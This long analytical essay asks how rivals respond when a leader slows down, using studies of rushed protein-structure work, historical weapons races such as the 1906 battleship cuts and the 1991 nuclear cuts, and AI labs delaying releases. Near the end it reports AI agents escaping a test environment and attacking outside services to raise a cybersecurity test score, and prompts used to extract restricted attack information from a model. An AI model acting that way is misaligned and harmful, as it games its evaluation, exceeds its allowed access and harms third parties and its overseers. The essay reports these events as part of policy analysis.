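Later work has weakened the case for a general rule. *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (Correa, 2012) reexamined the British data and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s but had no clear relationship with it afterward. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggests that the two countries may differ because British firms were closer to each other in technology.

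Profit margins are also a poor measure of the technological gap between competitors. Two firms with almost identical technology can both earn high margins if customers are reluctant to switch. A leader therefore can't use the inverted U to predict how its rival would respond to a smaller gap.

### Rushed work in structural biology

None of these studies measures how carefully firms worked. The closest measured substitute for safety comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein ask whether this competition lowers the quality of the results.

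They start with a model in which a scientist decides how many months, *m*, to spend on a project before publishing. More time raises the quality of the work, *Q*, but a rival may publish first and take more of the credit. Neither scientist can see the other's progress. Each knows only that the other, if there is one, began within *Δ* months of its own start. In equilibrium, both publish when

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/(2*Δc*).

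The left side is the proportional gain in quality from waiting a little longer. On the right, *r* is the ordinary loss from delay, and *g* is the chance that a rival exists. *θ*₁ is the credit for finishing first, *θ*₂ is the credit for finishing second, and *c* is the credit a scientist expects on average.

For example, suppose that quality is 1 − *e*^(−*m*/6), delay costs 2 percent a month, and the second team gets half as much credit as the first. These invented numbers give the following results:

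| Chance of a rival | Greatest difference in start dates | Months spent | Quality (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 13.4 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 6 months | 9.4 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 6 months | 7.0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 12 months | 9.0 | 0.78 |

The model predicts that scientists will rush more when they are likely to have a rival and when the two probably started close together, because each month of delay then carries a greater risk of losing. If both teams got equal credit, they would take as long as a team with no rival. The model also predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed, since they attract the most rivals.

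Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, using the first structure released for each protein. They combined three measures of quality: how much detail the experimental data contain, how well the proposed structure fits data set aside for checking, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't inflate them.

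They measured a project's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the species, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared a project at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with one at the 10th.

The more important project was about 60 percent more likely to end in a close race, with its chance rising from about 6 to 10 percent. Scientists finished it about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 22 months, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (If quality follows a bell curve, this is the difference between an average structure and one that about three quarters of the others surpass.)

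This loss can matter for drug design, where a common guideline requires enough detail to distinguish features 2.5 angstroms (a quarter of a billionth of a meter) apart. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories in the sample do not meet this guideline.

### Separating competition from importance

Important proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduces the difference by only about a tenth. When Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, the difference is still about 0.5 standard deviations, so careless scientists choosing important projects can't fully explain it.

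Their main comparison is with structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race because they receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. These groups publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other laboratories. If important proteins are harder for everyone to solve, their structures should be of lower quality in both groups. Any additional drop in quality at the other laboratories is then likely to come from competition.

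| Change from a less important to a more important project | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from collecting data to submitting the structure | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

For unimportant proteins, the two groups produce work of similar quality. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 standard deviations a cautious estimate of competition's effect, because structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

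The comparison assumes that any hidden difficulty rises equally with importance in both groups. Even without a rival, a scientist may stop improving an important structure because a good journal will take it anyway. This would hardly affect groups that seldom publish, so it could also explain the difference between the groups. Quality still falls with importance among papers in the same journal, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

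The most direct test gives less support to the idea that racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein count a project as a race if a second team had already submitted its protein structure when the first team's became public. Teams in these races finished about five months faster than others, but the quality of their structures differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

They argue that this measure is too noisy, because many scientists fear a rival who never appears. They instead use the fact that human proteins attract more competition because of their medical value. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. The extra competition this predicts is associated with work that is two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations worse. This shows an effect of competition only if work on human proteins has no other reason to be worse.

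Noise can't be the whole explanation, however, because it should shrink the effects on speed and quality in the same proportion. The effect on speed is about 12 times smaller in the direct test than in the one based on human proteins. The same shrinkage would leave a difference in quality of about 0.6 standard deviations, but the observed difference is 0.02. Perhaps better laboratories are more often in races, which would hide some of the damage to quality, or perhaps human proteins are harder to solve for reasons other than their size.

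A survey experiment avoids these problems by varying only the likelihood of a rival. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a competing team was very unlikely planned to take 17 months on average, while those told that one was very likely planned to take 11. The second group also planned fewer checks, but the reduction was only 3.4 percent on Hill and Stein's index, and between 5 and 10 percent for the most substantial checks, such as repeating key experiments.

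The scientists therefore planned to cut their time by about a third while dropping few of their checks. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered, from immunology to optics. Only about one in twelve of those contacted replied, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

There is strong evidence that competition makes scientists hurry and fairly good evidence that it lowers the quality of their work, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

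### What happened to the rushed structures

When Hill and Stein replaced each first structure in their analysis with the best version submitted since, they found that later scientists had restored about three quarters of the quality lost to competition. But an improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

The repairs were also expensive, because a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Using a figure of about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that the repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which repeated structures they count. These estimates may be too high, because they assume none of the repeated work would have happened without racing. Better equipment would probably have led scientists to redo some structures anyway.

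They compare this with AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, in which some participants accidentally received half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure. The company could have corrected the mistake only by starting again with new participants. In both cases, taking longer would have been cheaper for the first team.

Other scientists can redo a poor protein structure because the first version does little harm in the meantime, but developers of a dangerous technology may not get a second attempt.

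### What carries over to a leader that slows down

The disk-drive makers kept innovating when they were behind, and the drug companies mostly kept to their existing budgets. A leader should therefore not assume that its rival will give up, but these data also do not show rivals suddenly trying harder when the leader slows down. The drug companies had many prizes to compete for, so a race for one enormous prize could be very different.

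Hill and Stein's quality results also don't transfer directly to a race with a known leader, because they measure whether a rival is likely to exist, not how far behind it is. Their model implies that closer rivals rush more, but the scientists in their data couldn't see how close their rivals were. A leader that knows it is a year ahead might feel much less pressure than a scientist who fears an unseen competitor.

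The pressure to hurry also depends on what second place is worth. Structural biology is far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. If scientists hurry for a prize this modest, developers who expect the winner to take nearly everything may hurry more.

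Extra time also helps only if it improves the work. Hill and Stein point out that their prediction fits fields where quality comes from steady effort, and may fail where quality depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. More months of testing would probably make a dangerous system safer, but pausing to wait for a new idea about safety might produce nothing.

None of these studies includes a leader that chose to slow down for the public good. The structural-genomics groups did careful work for a public purpose, but they were not leaders giving up a race. The data also do not show whether their example made other laboratories more careful.

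Structural biology once had a custom that gave leaders more time. Growing a usable crystal is often the hardest step. Scientists who succeeded would announce it, and others usually left the protein to them. The leader could then work carefully without fear of losing. Hill and Stein report that the custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and scientists now keep their projects secret.

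## History: states that slowed in weapons races

Governments in weapons races have sometimes chosen to slow down, or seriously considered it, and historians can often learn what both sides were thinking. Nobody can measure the chance of a war that never happened, so these cases are better evidence about how rivals respond than about total risk.

### Britain builds fewer battleships

In 1906 Britain had the world's strongest navy and had just launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. The previous government had recommended starting four large armored ships a year. In July the new Liberal government told Parliament that it would start only three that year and two the next, adding a third to the next year's program if a peace conference at The Hague failed to agree on arms reductions. Edmund Robertson, speaking for the Admiralty, said that the plan would show Britain's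 good faith and that the navy was already strong enough for the cuts not to endanger its supremacy (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*, 1906).

The conference produced no reductions, so Britain started three ships in 1907–8 and two the following year. Germany, which by then had the second-largest navy, passed a law in 1908 that raised its rate from three ships a year to four. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) gives the German figures below, which are the rates under the laws of 1906 and 1908.

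| Budget year | Original British plan | Actual British program | German program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | 18 |

Britain ordered four fewer ships than planned in the first three years and five more than planned in the next two, so by 1911 it had ordered one more ship than planned despite its early restraint.

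Britain's lead in finished ships lasted longer than its lead in ships finished or under construction. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, counts both finished and unfinished ships of the new types, and finds that Britain led Germany by nine to four in late 1907 but only by ten to nine at the end of 1908. In the summer of 1910, Britain still had ten ready for war and Germany had five, according to figures that Prime Minister Herbert Asquith gave Parliament (Hansard, 1910).

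### Whether Germany was responding to British restraint

Reginald McKenna, Britain's navy minister, argued in 1909 that Britain had tried to lead by example and Germany had not followed. Over three years, he said, Britain had laid down eight large ships and Germany eleven (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, 1909). But most of the German ships were not a response to Britain. McKenna's yearly figures match German programs of three, three and four ships, plus one started early. Germany had been starting three large ships a year for a decade, so only two of the eleven went beyond its old pace.

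Historians disagree about why Germany sped up. Sondhaus argues that British complacency after 1906 enabled Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, to propose the 1908 law. Others think Tirpitz had wanted a much larger fleet all along. In November 1905, eight months before the British cuts, he had already set a goal of a permanent rate of three ships a year. The historian Jonathan Steinberg conceded that parts of an earlier article on the 1908 law were wrong after Volker Berghahn published evidence of German plans from 1903 and 1904 for a gigantic expansion. Domestic politics also helped the law. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalls that German parties were already competing to support a new law in the summer of 1907, before the navy office had decided to ask for one. Tirpitz was defending a failed policy by then, but this detail doesn't help his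 defense.

The two readings are compatible. British restraint may have made a fourth ship each year seem worthwhile to Germany, even though it did not create the German ambition. Tirpitz was aiming for a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, which naval strategists thought would have an even chance in battle. Every ship that Britain did not build brought that target closer. This resembles the multi-stage races, in which a follower tries harder as the gap closes.

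Britain also made an explicit offer in December 1908, when Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told the German ambassador that Britain might build fewer ships if Germany slowed down. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow wanted to respond and drafted a plan to start three ships a year until 1914 and two a year until 1917, instead of four a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Germany would have ended up with the same number of ships, only later. Tirpitz rejected the plan as a "humiliation" and was secretly preparing another law to add ships after 1911, when construction was due to slow. The Kaiser had already refused any limit in August 1908.

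Models usually treat the follower as one player, but in Germany the chancellor wanted to reciprocate and the head of the navy office could stop him. The government had also made it harder to change course. Asquith told Parliament in 1910 that Germany, when asked to slow down, had replied that its Navy Law set the pace and that only another act of the German parliament could change it.

### The scare of 1909

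In late 1908 the British Admiralty learned that Germany had ordered ships ahead of its published schedule. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how this became a public panic. Britain expected to have 18 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty calculated that Germany might have 17 by then, or even 21, but Germany actually had ten.

The original report was true. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that the navy had promised shipyards the contracts for two ships months early, and said it did so to get a better price. The mistake was to assume that ships started early would also finish early, which neither of them did.

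This mistake mattered because Britain thought its lead lay in shipbuilding capacity. For years it could build warships faster and in greater numbers than anyone else, so it could wait for a rival to move and still finish ahead, like the leader with more resources in Gan's simulations. Between 1905 and 1908, British naval attachés in Berlin reported that German shipyards were expanding and that Krupp, which made the heavy guns, was growing quickly. The head of naval intelligence concluded that Britain could no longer build faster than Germany. The attachés had seen excellent factories, but the Admiralty's surviving papers contain little sign that it knew what slowed production. The German navy kept changing its designs, and the only suppliers of armor plate delivered late.

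Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get a larger budget. David Lloyd George, who opposed the extra ships in the cabinet, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". Seligmann makes a good case that the fear was sincere. McKenna had been a strict advocate of low military spending and risked his political career by demanding eight ships. The navy still described the early contracts as fact in its internal documents in 1913, long after the panic had ended.

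In 1909 Parliament approved four ships and four more on a contingent basis, and McKenna confirmed the second four in July. He said that Britain's superiority was great enough to allow three years of restraint, but that another 10 or 15 years of matching Germany ship for ship would end it. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the Opposition, blamed the restraint, arguing that a steady program would have avoided the sudden expense and much of the hostility in the press. Asquith replied that the first ships of a new type are experimental and soon become obsolete, so it was sensible to build few. The disk-drive industry suggests a drawback to Asquith's approach, since leading firms there seem to have been most vulnerable when a new generation of drives began.

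Britain kept its lead. By 1914 it had 45 of the new ships in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 percent as many, which was short of Tirpitz's goal of two thirds. Bönker thinks British wealth decided the race almost as soon as it started. The race made both countries more hostile and distrustful, but Bönker does not think it caused the decision for war in 1914.

### A German decision that the Allies could not see

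In 1942 many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead in the race to build an atomic bomb. That June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg told armaments minister Albert Speer and a group of military leaders that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time, and Germany gave up the idea (Max Planck Society, *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*). Research continued, but Germany never turned it into an industrial program like the American Manhattan Project (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Race for the Bomb*).

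Germany did not slow down for the sake of safety. One view is that its scientists did their best but the government saw little need for a new weapon while Germany seemed to be winning the war. Another is that the scientists held back so that politicians would not take an interest in a bomb. Speer was also reluctant to raise the subject with Hitler, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

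Whatever the reason, the German decision did not slow the Allies, because they did not know about it. American scientists produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, which German scientists never managed, yet the Americans kept racing against an imagined rival. Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that the German project mattered mainly because of how others perceived it. He finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German one.

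Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor in Berlin who spied for Britain, did hear about the decision within days. Sharing this information probably would not have prevented the atomic age, although Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, suggests that it might have. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, American officials knew that it had no bomb, and they continued anyway. The news might have had more effect in 1942, when the American project was still small, but one spy's report would hardly have convinced officials who had good reason to suspect deception.

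### The debate over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. Galison and Bernstein (1989) describe a debate over whether anyone could build it, whether it would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs, and whether a country could in good conscience build a weapon that would probably kill civilians.

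In October 1949, a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the government not to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought that other countries would hold back only if the United States did so first. It also thought that the American lead in atomic weapons was large enough to protect the country even if the Soviet Union secretly built the new bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, added that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that without its own the United States would then be a second-class power.

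President Harry Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950. Four days earlier, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open how much the confession influenced Truman's decision, but finds that it definitely influenced his second order, which was to speed up the work.

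The United States did not hold back, so historians can only speculate about how the Soviet Union would have responded if it had. Soviet work would probably have continued. Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet physicists were already developing a hydrogen bomb in 1948, and Sakharov later wrote in *Memoirs* that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, however, argued in The New York Review of Books that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, because neither ever asked the other about an alternative. Bundy is right that nobody tested Soviet intentions, but Sakharov knew the program from the inside, and an offer would have had to persuade Stalin.

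But the committee's advice did not depend on persuading Stalin. The United States took 33 months from Truman's decision to test its first full hydrogen bomb, in November 1952. If it had waited to start its program until the Soviet test of August 1953, a program of the same length would have reached a test in the spring of 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The device tested in August 1953 used some fusion but was probably no more powerful than the largest American fission bomb, and the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs while it caught up.

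The United States might have done better than that. Theoretical research would have continued in the meantime, and the Soviet program might have gone more slowly without an American one to compete with. The United States could also have done worse, because the design that worked depended on a 1951 idea that scientists in a smaller program might have found later. The reasoning is similar to the case for using catch-up time. A leader can risk holding back, even if it does not trust its rival, when it will see the rival moving and can respond before the difference becomes decisive.

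### Two halts in nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The halt lasted almost three years, even though they had signed no binding agreement and President Dwight Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume. As Schelling argued, a complete halt is easy to recognize. Large explosions are also hard to hide, although small underground ones were difficult to detect at the time.

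The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of October, the Soviet Union had exploded the most powerful bomb in history. It blamed its decision to resume on French tests, which had begun during the halt, and on Western threats over Berlin. It also had military reasons, since it was far behind in long-range missiles. The size of the test series suggests that preparations began well before the announcement. Each side's readiness to resume may have helped sustain the halt, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the United States could not see the Soviet Union preparing to end it.

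Mikhail Gorbachev tried another halt to nuclear testing in 1985, this time without the United States. When the plan was first reported, a retired American admiral told the Los Angeles Times in *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* that the wording was "troublesome" because it left unclear whether the Soviet Union would stop only if the United States did. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August, although the United States continued.

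The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda. It paid more attention in December, when Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors, as Time reported, but still did not join. When Gorbachev extended the halt to January 1987, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

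American analysts who monitored Soviet broadcasts thought the extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the West (FBIS, 1986). They also noticed that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the halt to the Soviet public, and thought he might be under pressure to end it. In December, a group of senior Soviet officials proposed resuming tests after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). The Soviet Union did so in February, after more than 18 months without a test.

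The Soviet Union could have wanted both good publicity and a test ban, and it gave up testing for so long that the pause was more than a gesture. But its sincerity may not have mattered much. If the United States thought it needed to test regardless of what the Soviet Union did, even a fully credible offer would have failed. A follower that sees little danger behaves the same way in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

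Gorbachev's wider campaign had some success. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* reports that the Reagan administration did not respond positively to a Soviet plan for abolishing nuclear weapons. The Soviet side could salvage only the part on intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries agreed to eliminate in a 1987 treaty.

### Biological weapons after 1969

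*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program but continued defensive research. The United States gave up little military power, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

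Nixon's decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed in 1972. At the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its own program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which describes a book by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The Soviet program became by far the largest in history and continued under Russia into at least the 1990s.

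The Soviet expansion followed American restraint but may not have been a response to it, since the Soviet program dated back to the 1920s. Soviet biologists also had their own reason to support the program, because military money could pay for genetic research, in which their country had fallen behind. On this reading, the Soviet Union would have expanded its program regardless of American restraint.

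A different explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had stopped. American intelligence was using a double agent, General Dmitri Polyakov, to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological program. The reports arrived at about the time Soviet leaders were making decisions about their own program. If they believed the reports, one part of the American government was undermining another's restraint. This would explain some of the Soviet fear, though probably not the size or duration of the Soviet program.

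The American decision was public, but the 1972 convention had no inspections to confirm that either side was obeying it. Defensive research can also look like weapons work from outside, since both may require growing the same germs. The United States knew much less about the Soviet program than it needed to. By December 1985, an official report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* had accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but the Soviet expansion had begun more than a decade earlier.

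The Soviet Union could hide its progress, and the United States was unlikely to race again. Both conditions undermine restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the model assumes that getting ahead is profitable, and the United States had given up these weapons partly because it saw little military use for them. Racing again would therefore have been a poor punishment, and the United States would have gained little from detecting Soviet progress sooner unless it could use the evidence to press Moscow in some other way.

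### The cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. He did not wait for a treaty, but he challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. The next day, bomber crews taxied their planes away from the alert areas at all 11 American strategic air bases. For the first time in over 30 years, no American bombers were on alert, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012).

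Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts on October 5, eight days after Bush. When Bush announced further cuts the following January, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded within a day. Koch reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period. NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons from service.

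This is the best historical example of reciprocal restraint, and it resembles Osgood's strategy except that the first step was large. But it does not prove that Bush's announcement caused the Soviet cuts. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* calls the Soviet reaction "immediate and positive" and finds that Moscow's reasons were close to Washington's. A failed coup in August had shown how unstable the Soviet Union was, and both governments had reason to worry about who would control thousands of scattered weapons if it broke up.

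Bush's announcement probably affected the speed and form of the Soviet cuts more than the desire for them. Each side already wanted fewer weapons, and the first step gave each a reason to expect the other to follow. A small group of officials on each side could act without spending years negotiating a treaty.

The pledges were not legally binding, and because neither side could verify them, it is hard to know how fully each complied. The American cuts were also partly reversible, because civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for ship-launched cruise missiles. The United States did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

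### The cases compared

| Case | Who led? | What slowed? | Could the rival see it? | What did the rival do? | Did danger fall? | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1906–8 | Britain, by a lot | New battleships | Yes | Built faster, largely under existing plans | No, distrust grew | Follower tries harder as the gap closes |
| Germany, 1942 | Unclear at first, then the United States | Work toward an atomic bomb | No | Expanded its own project | No | Hidden positions |
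| United States, 1949–50 | United States | Nothing, in the end | A public pledge, yes | Already working on a hydrogen bomb | No | Catch-up time |
| Joint test halt, 1958–61 | United States, in missiles | All nuclear tests | Mostly | Held back, then resumed | For a time, with less fallout | Joint pacing with a threat to resume |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Roughly even | Soviet nuclear tests | Yes, mostly | Kept testing | Little direct effect | Follower sees little danger |
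| United States, 1969 | Both advanced | Biological weapons | Only in part | Expanded its program in secret | American risk fell, Soviet risk rose | Hidden progress |
| United States, 1991 | Roughly even | Short-range weapons and bomber alerts | In part | Made similar cuts | Yes | First step changes expectations |

In four of these cases, one state openly took the first step and then waited to see what its rival would do. The rival responded in kind only in 1991. Four cases are too few to show how often restraint works. Even if they had been chosen at random, one success in four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent.

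These cases are well known because something dramatic followed. Britain's cuts are famous because of the panic in 1909, and the American decision on biological weapons is especially striking because of the secret Soviet program. Historians would have less to write about if a state slowed down and its rival quietly did the same or did nothing. Nobody has a complete list of slowdowns, so we can't calculate how often each result occurs.

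The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. In 1991 relations between the superpowers were much better than in 1985, the weapons had lost much of their military value, and both sides feared losing control of them. Any of these could explain why Moscow responded to Bush when Washington had not responded to Gorbachev. Verification alone probably can't explain the difference, because Gorbachev offered inspections in 1985 and got no response, while the 1991 cuts succeeded without inspections. Inspections might have made a difference in the biological weapons case, where the rival was willing to break its promise.

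There is no good evidence in any of these cases that restraint caused a rival to start a program it would not otherwise have had. Germany had planned a larger fleet before Britain slowed down, and Soviet scientists were working on hydrogen bombs and biological weapons before the United States decided what to do about either. Restraint may have affected the pace of rival programs, as Germany's addition of a fourth battleship each year suggests. But a leader that blames its restraint for everything a rival does next will usually overstate its own influence. The same caution applies to crediting American restraint for the Soviet cuts of 1991, since Gorbachev had wanted cuts for years.

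### Weapons and accidents

Most weapons cause a catastrophe only if someone decides to use them, so building fewer battleships could make Britain safer only by changing what Germany did. When a technology can harm its maker by accident, a leader can also reduce its own risk by slowing down. That is the main benefit of slowing down, and history provides little evidence about it. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, since taking bombers off alert in 1991 reduced the risk of an accident whether or not Gorbachev responded.

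Unlike in the battleship race, the risk of accidents should also give a rival a selfish reason to be careful. Biological weapons are a test of this, because germs can escape and kill the people who made them. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued the program.

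## AI developers that held back, and what their rivals did

AI companies have held back several times since 2019. In most cases they delayed the release of a finished model while continuing to work on the next one. This gave rivals a chance to reach customers first.

### GPT-2, released in stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a text generator called GPT-2. It withheld the full model because people might use it to write fake news and spam or impersonate others. Instead, it released a version less than a tenth of the size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

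OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2: 6-Month Follow-Up* (2019) that it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. Some developers also copied OpenAI's caution, including the Allen Institute for AI, which adopted a staged release for a similar system. But two days after OpenAI published the follow-up, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

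OpenAI did not slow its research. In May 2020 it described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. The staged release of GPT-2 gave people time to look for misuse, and OpenAI found no strong evidence of any. But the staged release lasted only as long as everyone who could copy the model chose not to publish a copy. Far fewer groups can afford to copy the most advanced models today.

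### Chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept to themselves

Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not turn it into a public product. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to release an earlier chatbot. Executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, as Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2023. Both left in 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

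Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had hurried partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, OpenAI was racing against products that Google and Anthropic were holding back, a mistake similar to the one the Allies made about the German bomb program in 1942. Neither company had publicly committed to waiting, so OpenAI had no reason to count on their restraint.

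Google reacted quickly once it was behind. The New York Times reported that managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 and that an internal presentation the next month described plans to "recalibrate" how much risk the company accepted in releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared and opened it to the public in March 2023. Some staff who reviewed Bard thought it was not ready, but Google's head of AI governance overruled them, according to Bloomberg. She said a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

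Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic said it was releasing Claude because the model was no longer as far ahead of what the public could already use.

The delays probably kept capable chatbots from the public for some months, but they did not stop a rival from starting a commercial race. Google then became less cautious, as the models predict for a careful leader that falls behind. Because Google had kept doing research throughout, its experience is evidence about delaying release, not about slowing development.

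### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike, so they could repair their software. Unauthorized users reportedly gained access anyway, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*.

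The restriction on models of this class did not last long. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Within days, the Trump administration cut off foreign access to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model, and that officials were also worried about Chinese access.

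Anthropic had again delayed release but not development, and its rivals were close behind. On August 7, four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety rules. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI would have moved faster or slower if Anthropic had released Mythos immediately.

The restriction may have had more effect on governments. Three days after the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks. They would not have had this warning if the model had stayed entirely secret.

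### OpenAI pauses some of its training

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

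OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting slowdown in development. The company immediately paused research tasks in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools connected to the internet, then reviewed the tasks one at a time. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it planned to deploy. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller runs continued.

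Some of the new precautions are also a continuing burden. OpenAI now monitors training and tests that involve tools for all its strongest models, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

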